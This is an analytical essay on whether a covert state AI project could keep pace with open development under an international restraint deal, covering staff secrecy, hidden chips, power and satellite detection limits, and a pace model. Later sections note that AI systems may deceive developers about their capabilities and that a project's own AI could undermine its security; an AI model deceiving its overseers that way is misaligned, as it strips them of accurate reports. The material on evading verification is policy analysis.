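Security checks would exclude different people in different countries. A senior researcher at a leading American AI company told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at such companies were born abroad, many of them in China. AI Frontiers notes that, by one measure, almost half of the world's top AI researchers come from China. An American project that rejected everyone with close ties to China would lose many of its best candidates. For a Chinese project, the difficulty would be that many of its best candidates live abroad.

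A standard American background check can take months or years. Security professionals told Harris and Harris that the process for the highest clearances was too slow and missed useful information. Harris and Harris suggest that good private firms could do better checks much faster. A small project could choose people who already have clearance, but few of them are likely to be leading AI researchers.

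Working conditions would put off some recruits. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Harris and Harris expect many of the best to accept remote sites and surveillance, because they see their work as a calling. A restraint deal might make recruitment easier, since startups could no longer offer work on the most capable models. But a covert project can't advertise, and everyone who turned down an offer would know something about it.

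Keeping staff quiet may be harder than finding them. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of exposing the project each year, independently of the others. A project with 50 staff would then have a 61% chance of staying secret that year, while one with 500 would have less than a 1% chance. The true risk per person could be much lower in a country with closed borders and a feared secret police, conditions that helped the Soviet biological weapons program stay hidden for so long.

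AI researchers in the United States have not been especially discreet. Harris and Harris say they were hearing about companies' secret training runs as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who spoke about the widening gap between AI's power and human control of it. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a revolt within their companies. People who object this openly to lawful work would probably object even more to breaking a treaty.

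Some secrets do hold for a while. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the National Security Agency that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that this stayed secret for months. This was much easier to keep secret than a covert project would be, because the companies were informing their government rather than hiding from inspectors.

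States can also make leaving difficult. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly required some employees to hand in their passports, and local governments reportedly called headhunters who tried to recruit its staff and told them to stop. The parties to a restraint deal, meanwhile, could reward and protect people who report violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes such programs as relatively simple and ready to use, but says their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. A project therefore has a strong reason to stay small, which may slow it more than the security checks do.

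### Chips and electricity

A covert project would have to buy its chips through intermediaries or divert them from lawful users. Chinese companies have already obtained restricted chips through subsidiaries and shell companies, so secret purchases are possible. Nobody seems to have published how much buying this way adds to the price or delivery time. The buyer also has to accept whatever chips are available, which might be a mix of older models, and may find it hard to ask the manufacturer for help when something fails.

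A very large data center may be impossible to hide. Everyone Harris and Harris asked, including intelligence officials and energy specialists, agreed that the United States could not hide the energy use of a superintelligence project from its adversaries. Their agreement concerns projects that need gigawatts of power, as much as millions of homes use.

Smaller projects use less power, roughly in proportion to their number of chips. An H100 uses about 1,340 watts, including its share of the server, and cooling and other equipment can add another 30%. A data center with 100,000 H100s therefore needs up to 174 megawatts, about as much as 110,000 American homes. One with 1,000 needs about 1.7 megawatts. Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat that the building must remove. Newer chips do more calculations with the same power, so over time a data center of a given size will be able to hold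 a more capable project.

Hiding a data center mainly limits its size, and may add little expense below that limit. Iran's hidden enrichment plant at Fordow was likewise much smaller than the one at Natanz. The loss to an AI project depends on how much it could do with the chips that fit in a hidden data center.

Secrecy could also delay construction. Even a data center built openly can take well over a year to complete, and some of its parts have waiting lists of several years. Large gas power plants take five to seven years to build in the United States, although energy specialists told Harris and Harris that faster permits and supplies could cut this to just over two years. A government can give a project priority, but if the project is covert, the government needs an explanation for that priority that suppliers and local officials will believe.

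Security and concealment also conflict. Harris and Harris recommend new sites far from cities, which are easier to guard and harder for spies to approach. But a large new building in an empty area, with its own power supply, is easy to notice from above. A covert project might therefore have to accept a site that is harder to defend or more expensive to run.

Running covert work in part of a declared data center would avoid new construction, but it would share the building with lawful work that inspectors may be checking. Baker and colleagues propose measuring a data center's power use to see whether its declared work accounts for the total. The sensors for this are not ready, and Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around them until the technology improves. If the sensors worked, only a small part of the data center could be hidden.

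### Training across several sites

Splitting a project among several data centers makes each one smaller, but the chips in a large training run have to exchange results repeatedly. Links between distant sites carry less data than the cables inside a building, so some chips spend time waiting. In a hypothetical case where they wait a fifth of the time, the run would take 25% longer. The real delay would depend on the links and the training method.

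Intelligence specialists told Harris and Harris that links between sites in different states would be unusable, even over private cables, because they would be too easy to attack. This may be too pessimistic, since their report also discusses how to monitor such links if a project has to use them. The specialists were also considering a known project that a powerful enemy was determined to steal from.

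Much AI research can be done in small experiments that run separately, with only their conclusions shared, so splitting it across sites loses little computing time. The split could still separate researchers from each other if each site has its own staff and security rules limit contact between sites. Such separation was a persistent problem in the Soviet biological program.

### Working without users

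Having no customers frees a covert project's computing power for research and also saves its staff a lot of work. Patel (2026), who hosts a technology podcast, argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that preparing a model for release slows a company's research. The company has to build safety filters and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud companies, consult lawyers and train the model for tasks such as designing slides.

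A hidden model is also harder to copy. Outsiders can partly reproduce a public model by asking it many questions and training a smaller model on the answers. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to ensure that nobody could extract sensitive information from a model on the internet.

The project would lose the chance to learn from how other people use its models. Patel thinks companies should have to release each new model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to develop the next one, partly because public use would help them find and fix unwanted behavior. Most of these faults would not stop a covert project from training a more capable model, but they could matter a great deal if its leaders relied on that model for something important.

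Lawful companies also limit outside criticism. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they were worried about trade secrets. But the companies still hear what those evaluators find, while a covert project would hear only from reviewers who knew its secret.

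### Replacing people with AI agents

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could reduce the number of people who know the secret. Schneier (2026), in *Using AI for Weapons Development*, quotes an Anthropic report about a group in northern Yemen that used Claude, the company's model, instead of human software engineers to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group ran several copies of Claude at once and gave each a role, such as writing code or reviewing it. It apparently avoided recruiting engineers, but Anthropic noticed what it was doing. A covert AI project would run the same risk of being noticed if it relied on another company's agents.

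AI was already writing much of the code at leading companies in early 2025. Insiders at one lab told Harris and Harris that, as of February, AI had written as much as half of the lab's code, and they expected the share to reach 75% by the end of that year. Agents can probably do more now, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer. But writing code is only one part of research, so agents could probably replace a smaller share of the staff than the share of code they write.

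Replacing half the staff with AI agents would still leave a large project likely to be exposed. At the 1% yearly risk per person used above, cutting the staff from 500 to 250 raises the chance of a year without exposure from 0.7% to 8%. Cutting it to 50 raises the chance to 61%, so the benefit becomes large only when agents can do nearly all the work.

That point may still be some way off. Patel wrote in December 2026 that, as far as the data showed, AI had not yet automated any white-collar job from end to end, though he thought it was probably only a year or two away. AI research could be automated sooner than other office work, since the leading companies planned to automate it, according to insiders who spoke to Harris and Harris. Until the companies succeed, a covert project would probably still need some excellent researchers, especially if it wanted to move ahead of published work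 instead of applying it.

AI agents may reduce the problem of tacit knowledge before they can replace the best researchers. New staff can need years of practice, as the virologists at the Soviet institute Vector did. Once a model has learned to run and debug experiments, copying it transfers that skill immediately, without security clearances or the isolation of staff from their former colleagues. But the model will lack some know-how that nobody wrote down, such as how to keep an unusual collection of chips running.

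Agents could also reduce the harm from compartmentalization. One agent could read every team's results and point out connections without letting the teams see each other's work. But whoever controlled that agent would have access to the whole project. Harris and Harris warn that automated research could leave a company's most advanced work in the hands of a few people, or even one. They also warn that a project's own AI systems might undermine its security, so replacing people with AI does not remove every possible leak.

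Replacing people with AI agents would make chips and power matter more. Agents run on the same kinds of chips that the project needs for its experiments, so it would need more of the chips it has to hide. The table shows an example with invented numbers. An open project needs 12 months of research work followed by 12 months of experiments. Secrecy makes people's work take 50% longer but does not slow the agents, which otherwise work at the same speed as people.

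| Project | Research work (months) | Experiments (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Secret, people only | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Secret, agents do half the research work | 15 | 12 | 27 |
| Secret, agents do half the research work, a third fewer chips for experiments | 15 | 18 | 33 |

In this example, agents halve the delay from secrecy, but losing a third of the chips adds more time than they save. Faster agents would shorten the research work further, and the project would spend an even larger share of its time waiting for experiments.

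Agents are also a poor substitute for outside critics. Harris and Harris warn that AI systems may become increasingly able to deceive their developers about what they can do. An open company can check its agents' reports against rivals' results and customers' complaints, but a covert project would have to catch false reports itself. The more staff it had replaced with agents, the fewer people would be left to do this.

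## Whether a covert AI project could keep pace under a restraint deal

Whether a covert AI project fell behind would depend on how much secrecy slowed it and how fast the restraint deal let everyone else move. Slower open development would be easier to keep up with, but it would also give a cheater less to copy. The balance between these effects depends on whether the deal halts open development or only slows it.

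### A halt and a slowdown

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers fear that superintelligence would cause human extinction, proposes a halt in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ total calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site. The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, and it could last for decades.

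*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, proposes a managed slowdown of AI development. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the plan's aim as delaying superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to put nearly all AI chips in data centers that both can inspect. Companies keep training better models, but only up to a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of top human experts and use those models for safety research. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a forecast, and many of its numbers are its authors' judgments.

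### How many chips could stay hidden

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to a company and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million untraced. That is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, since most untraced chips presumably belong to ordinary businesses.

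Plan A predicts that inspectors would do better. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, gives the team's estimate that governments could find all but 1.5% of existing chips. One Plan A author has separately estimated that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. The covert project in the scenario is smaller still, with about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029.

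| Estimate | Share | Out of 20.2 million chips | Out of 200 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with no known owner (Koopmanschap and Barten) | about 5% | about 1 million | |
| Chips that inspectors would miss (Plan A) | 1.5% | 300,000 | 3 million |
| Computing power that China could divert (Plan A) | 0.5% | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Covert project in the scenario (Plan A) | 0.25% | | 500,000 |

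The 1.5% and 0.5% figures can both be right if they measure different things. Inspectors might miss 1.5% of all chips, but one government's project would probably collect only some of those. Hidden chips are also likely to be older than average, so 1.5% of the chips would provide less than 1.5% of the computing power. At one point, Alexander applies the 1.5% to each country's own chips. On that reading, the two figures would match only if China owned a third of the world's computing power, which is impossible while five American companies own 71% of it.

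Koopmanschap and Barten's figure is higher partly because it rests on public information, whereas a government that joined a deal could order chipmakers to hand over their customer records. A member of MIRI's team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but says nobody knows. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of Plan A, estimate that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centers that owners could declare. This fits the other estimates, though it doesn't show how much of the remaining 1% a single project could gather.

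The number of hidden chips matters more than their share of the total, as MIRI points out in its draft treaty. If inspectors miss 1.5% of chips, a deal signed when the world has 200 million H100-equivalents leaves 3 million hidden, compared with 300,000 for a deal signed at 20 million. This is a good reason not to delay a deal, unless tracking improves greatly in the meantime.

A covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would also have to power them. If the chips were all H100s, they would need up to 870 megawatts, including cooling. But Scher and Thiergart (2025) report in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. Chips three years newer than the H100 would therefore need about 210 megawatts to match that computing power. The reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few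 hundred megawatts, so a state might be able to produce that much power in secret.

A covert project could also split its chips among 50 sites, each using about 4 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. In its sample, it found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. Large data centers have distinctive cooling towers, whereas small ones use the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets. But with ten workers at each site, the project would need 500 people, probably too many to keep quiet for long.

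### What a cheater could copy

Plan A would require companies to publish their algorithms and training code while keeping their models' weights secret. This would let other countries and outside experts check that the work was safe. It would also weaken the incentive to invent better algorithms, because competitors could copy them at once, though a covert project could copy them too.

For this reason the AI Futures Project wants companies to make progress mainly by adding chips, which governments can count and guard. Some published methods would also be of little use to a small project because they require enormous computing power or a company's private data.

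One of the plan's authors has estimated how much AI progress a covert project could use under three policies. The estimates assume that half of progress comes from better algorithms and data and half from more computing power, and that a thief can obtain the gains from computing power only by stealing the resulting model weights.

| Policy | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | Total progress leaked | Safety information that reaches the public |
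|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish nearly all research | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Let isolated experts see it and publish summaries | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Keep it secret | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The original table labels the shares for algorithms and data "defended," but they must be the shares that leak. For the first policy, half of 67% plus half of 10% is 38.5%, the stated total. If 67% were the protected share, the total would be about 22%. It would also be odd for a policy of publishing everything to protect the most.

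Regulators could reduce the leakage by banning the methods that would help cheaters most. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, discusses an example from the scenario in which a Chinese company publishes early results in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. The method would be worth a lot of money, but it would undermine safety checks and be a "huge gift" to covert projects. Chinese regulators want to allow it, but American regulators want to ban it. After the two presidents argue, China accepts the ban.

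According to the critique, the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes except threats. If the presidents took six months to agree, a covert project would have had the published results all that time. A later ban could stop lawful companies from developing the method further, but the covert project would still know it.

### Keeping pace with a slowdown

A simple model can show when a covert project would gain ground. It measures every pace against the speed of open development just before the deal, which counts as 1. Let *r* be the pace of open development under the deal, *L* the share of its progress that leaks, and *k* the covert project's pace without any leaks. The project moves at *k* + *rL* in total, so it gains on open development when

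*k* > *r*(1 − *L*).

Suppose the deal slows open development to a fifth of its earlier pace (*r* = 0.2), and 38% of open progress leaks to the covert project. The covert project then gains ground if its own pace is above 0.124. Without leaks, it would need a pace above 0.2.

The project's own pace depends on its chips and on how much secrecy slows its work:

*k* = (1 − *s*)*c*ᵃ.

Here *c* is the project's computing power as a share of what open development used for research before the deal, and *s* is the secrecy cost. The exponent *a* describes the returns to computing power. To double its pace, a project needs four times as many chips if *a* is 0.5 and about ten times as many if *a* is 0.3, so having few chips slows a project less when *a* is lower. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research, so the covert project's 500,000 chips are 0.5% of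 the research total.

The table is illustrative because nobody has measured *s* for AI and the right exponent is uncertain. It includes the two larger estimates of hidden chips given above.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | *k* if *a* = 0.3, no secrecy cost | *k* if *a* = 0.3, half lost to secrecy | *k* if *a* = 0.5, no secrecy cost | *k* if *a* = 0.5, half lost to secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
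| 1 million | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 3 million | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

With 500,000 chips and an exponent of 0.3, the covert project gains ground if secrecy slows it by less than 39% and falls behind if the slowdown is larger. With an exponent of 0.5, the same project falls behind even if secrecy does not slow it. Secrecy therefore determines whether the project keeps pace over only part of the plausible range.

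More chips can make up for the lost productivity. With an exponent of 0.3, a project that has a million chips and loses half its productivity to secrecy has almost exactly the pace it needs to keep up. If inspectors found half of those chips, the project would fall clearly behind, so finding hidden chips can be as valuable as making secret work less efficient.

A covert project that progresses faster than open development may still take a long time to overtake it. In the most favorable case with 500,000 chips, the covert project advances at 0.28 times the pre-deal pace, including leaks, while open development advances at 0.2 times that pace. If the covert project starts behind by one year of pre-deal progress, it needs more than 12 years to catch up.

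The model also treats leaks as equally useful however close the project gets to the leader, which is too generous to the project. In Gan's model, a follower learns less from the leader as the gap closes and nothing once it has caught up. To overtake the leader, the follower must do its own research faster, so *k* has to exceed 0.2 rather than 0.124. With 500,000 chips and an exponent of 0.3, the project barely meets that threshold, and losing even 3% of its productivity to secrecy would make it fall short. The truth probably lies between the two models, since a project that is ahead overall can still learn from a paper containing an idea it missed.

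*Introducing Plan A* also calculates that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive strategic advantage. In the scenario's branch about a hidden Chinese project, superintelligence arrives around 2044. A reader asked the AI Futures Project why the covert project would need more than ten years for work that racing companies would have finished about a year after the pause began. The group answered that computing power drives progress and the covert project would have very little of it.

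Taking fourteen years to do about one year's work implies an average pace of about 0.07. This is lower than any of the illustrative model's results once leaks are included. One likely reason is that progress in the missing year would have been exceptionally fast, with enormous numbers of AI agents doing research for the leading companies. A project with a small fraction of those companies' chips could run only a small fraction of the agents.

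A slowdown that works badly would give the world less delay than the deal intended, but it would also make it harder for a cheater to catch up. One critic of the plan, in a discussion with the AI Futures Project, doubts that regulators could slow progress in algorithms by more than half. The critic imagines academics alerting an understaffed American agency to an improvement in an Indian model. By the time the agency's talks with Indian regulators make progress, European and American companies have probably copied the method. If open development continued at half speed, a covert project would need a pace above 0.31 to gain ground. Only the largest project in the table exceeds that pace, and only if secrecy does not reduce its productivity.

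A cheater would gain more from the planned pause in the mid-2030s than from the years before it, because open development would then stop altogether. By 2040 the scenario relies on better verification, including reliable lie detectors, to rule out covert projects. One of its authors gives those lie detectors about a two-thirds chance of working by then in such a world. If they don't, governments would enter the pause less sure that nobody was cheating.

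### Passing a rival that has halted

Under a full halt, *r* is zero, so any progress brings a covert project closer to the frozen frontier and eventually past it, as Biopreparat's work did after the United States had given up biological weapons. Secrecy affects only how long this takes. With an exponent of 0.3, a project with 500,000 chips takes about five years to close a gap of one year of pre-deal progress, or ten if secrecy halves its pace. With an exponent of 0.5, it takes 14 years, or 28 at half the pace.

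The limits on lawful training would also make a modest hidden cluster large by comparison. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, which is realistic for an H100, a cluster of 10,000 chips would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ calculations in about three days. In a year it could do more than 100 times as many calculations as the largest lawful training run.

The AI Futures Project cites the danger from covert projects as one drawback of a full halt. It argues that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, where lawful AI keeps improving, but might gain a lot if everyone else had stopped. It imagines negotiators still arguing in 2040 about how to restart while a hidden project is a few years from automating AI research. The group still says a halt might be better overall.

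Gan gives much shorter times, because the cheater in that model is a country secretly restarting its whole national program. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. If both sides keep adding chips during the pause, the time falls to 8.6 months after a one-year pause and 5.7 months after a two-year pause. A small hidden project could not keep adding chips if inspectors tracked new production, so it would catch up much more slowly.

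A leader overtaken during a pause may also regain its lead. In one of Gan's examples, the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and passes the leader. The leader then restarts and is still the first to build AI that is better than top human experts, because its research is much faster. The follower's temporary lead would matter only if the follower could use it before the leader caught up.

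### Why MIRI would restrict research too

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes measures to slow a cheater's progress as well as limit its supply of chips. A limit on chips alone would weaken over time, because better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. If outsiders kept publishing improvements at that rate for five years, 10,000 hidden chips could do what 2.4 million would have done at the start.

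Progress can also come in jumps. MIRI's treaty cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven. That equaled nearly two years of ordinary progress. A ban on open research would prevent a hidden project from getting such an invention from published work, although its own staff might still find one.

Research is hard to police because much of it needs few chips. MIRI proposes interviews, whistleblower protection, and auditors inside companies that used to do the banned work. Scher lists 28 possible ways to check a research ban. Inspectors could require medium-sized training runs to use approved methods and treat any new method as evidence of banned research. A covert project could then test its inventions at scale only on chips it had hidden.

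The small number of experts would help inspectors. MIRI's treaty puts the number of people with the relevant skills in the thousands or tens of thousands. A member of its team offers a gut estimate that if the best 500 stopped working, algorithms would improve at about a third of their current rate. If that is right, keeping track of a few hundred people could slow a covert project about as much as some large productivity losses from secrecy would. The estimate would be much less relevant once AI agents could replace those researchers.

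A halt would also leave governments with little idea of what a hidden project might have achieved after ten years, because there would be no lawful research at the frontier. One proposed solution is a closely supervised project with as many chips as a cheater could plausibly have. It would show governments what to expect, but it would also make some of the dangerous progress that the treaty was meant to prevent, and someone could steal the results.

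### Algorithms, aging chips and deterrence

The pace model assumes that computing power remains important. Some critics of Plan A think researchers will find a much more efficient way to build AI, after which a small cluster might be enough. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that no deal of this kind would work once someone could train dangerous AI on a university's computers, because too many people could hide the hardware. It gives this as a reason to finish the plan within a few decades. The objection also applies to MIRI's halt, but a halt that restricts research should at least delay the discovery of a more efficient method.

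Aging hardware would make it harder for a covert project to keep pace. One critic of Plan A suggests that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a project that needs more than a decade and can't buy replacements would run out of chips before it finished. But reliable figures on how long chips last seem to be lacking, and a project could make its supply last longer by running chips gently or keeping some in storage.

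Losing some of its chips would slow the project less than proportionally. If half of them failed, its pace would fall by 19% with an exponent of 0.3, or 29% with an exponent of 0.5. A lower exponent makes a small project faster relative to a larger one, and also harder to stop by attrition.

A government might also be afraid to start a covert project. The same critic puts the chance that spies would find one above 70%, and expects other countries to bomb it. That estimate assumes a world so worried about AI that it has already dismantled the factories that make advanced chips. If countries were less determined, one that found a hidden data center might hesitate to attack a nuclear power over it. The threat of attack would also do little to deter a leader who underestimated the risk of being caught.

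If leaders agreed to restrain AI because they were afraid of it, they might not want to build it in secret. Others reply that even a frightened government would be tempted, because each country can still gain an advantage by being slightly ahead. Such a government might ask for a lower limit and then exceed it by a little. Both arguments seem plausible, and which is right may depend on what leaders are afraid of. Leaders who think superintelligence would kill everyone have little reason to build it secretly, but those who mainly fear a rival's superintelligence have a strong reason to do so.

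Taking these considerations together, one of Plan A's authors estimates a roughly 20% risk that, within the first ten years, a covert project will overtake lawful development under the plan or come close enough to force a response. This estimate allows for the chance that nobody tries, so if the chance of a serious attempt were 50%, the risk given an attempt would be about 40%. That is high for a project expected to need more than a decade, but the figure includes projects that are only on track to overtake, and the estimates of hidden chips and their productivity are very uncertain.

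Plan A expresses more concern that the deal itself will fail. One author estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously weaken in its first ten years. Even a hopelessly slow covert project could contribute to that, because finding a few thousand hidden chips might convince the other side that there were many more.
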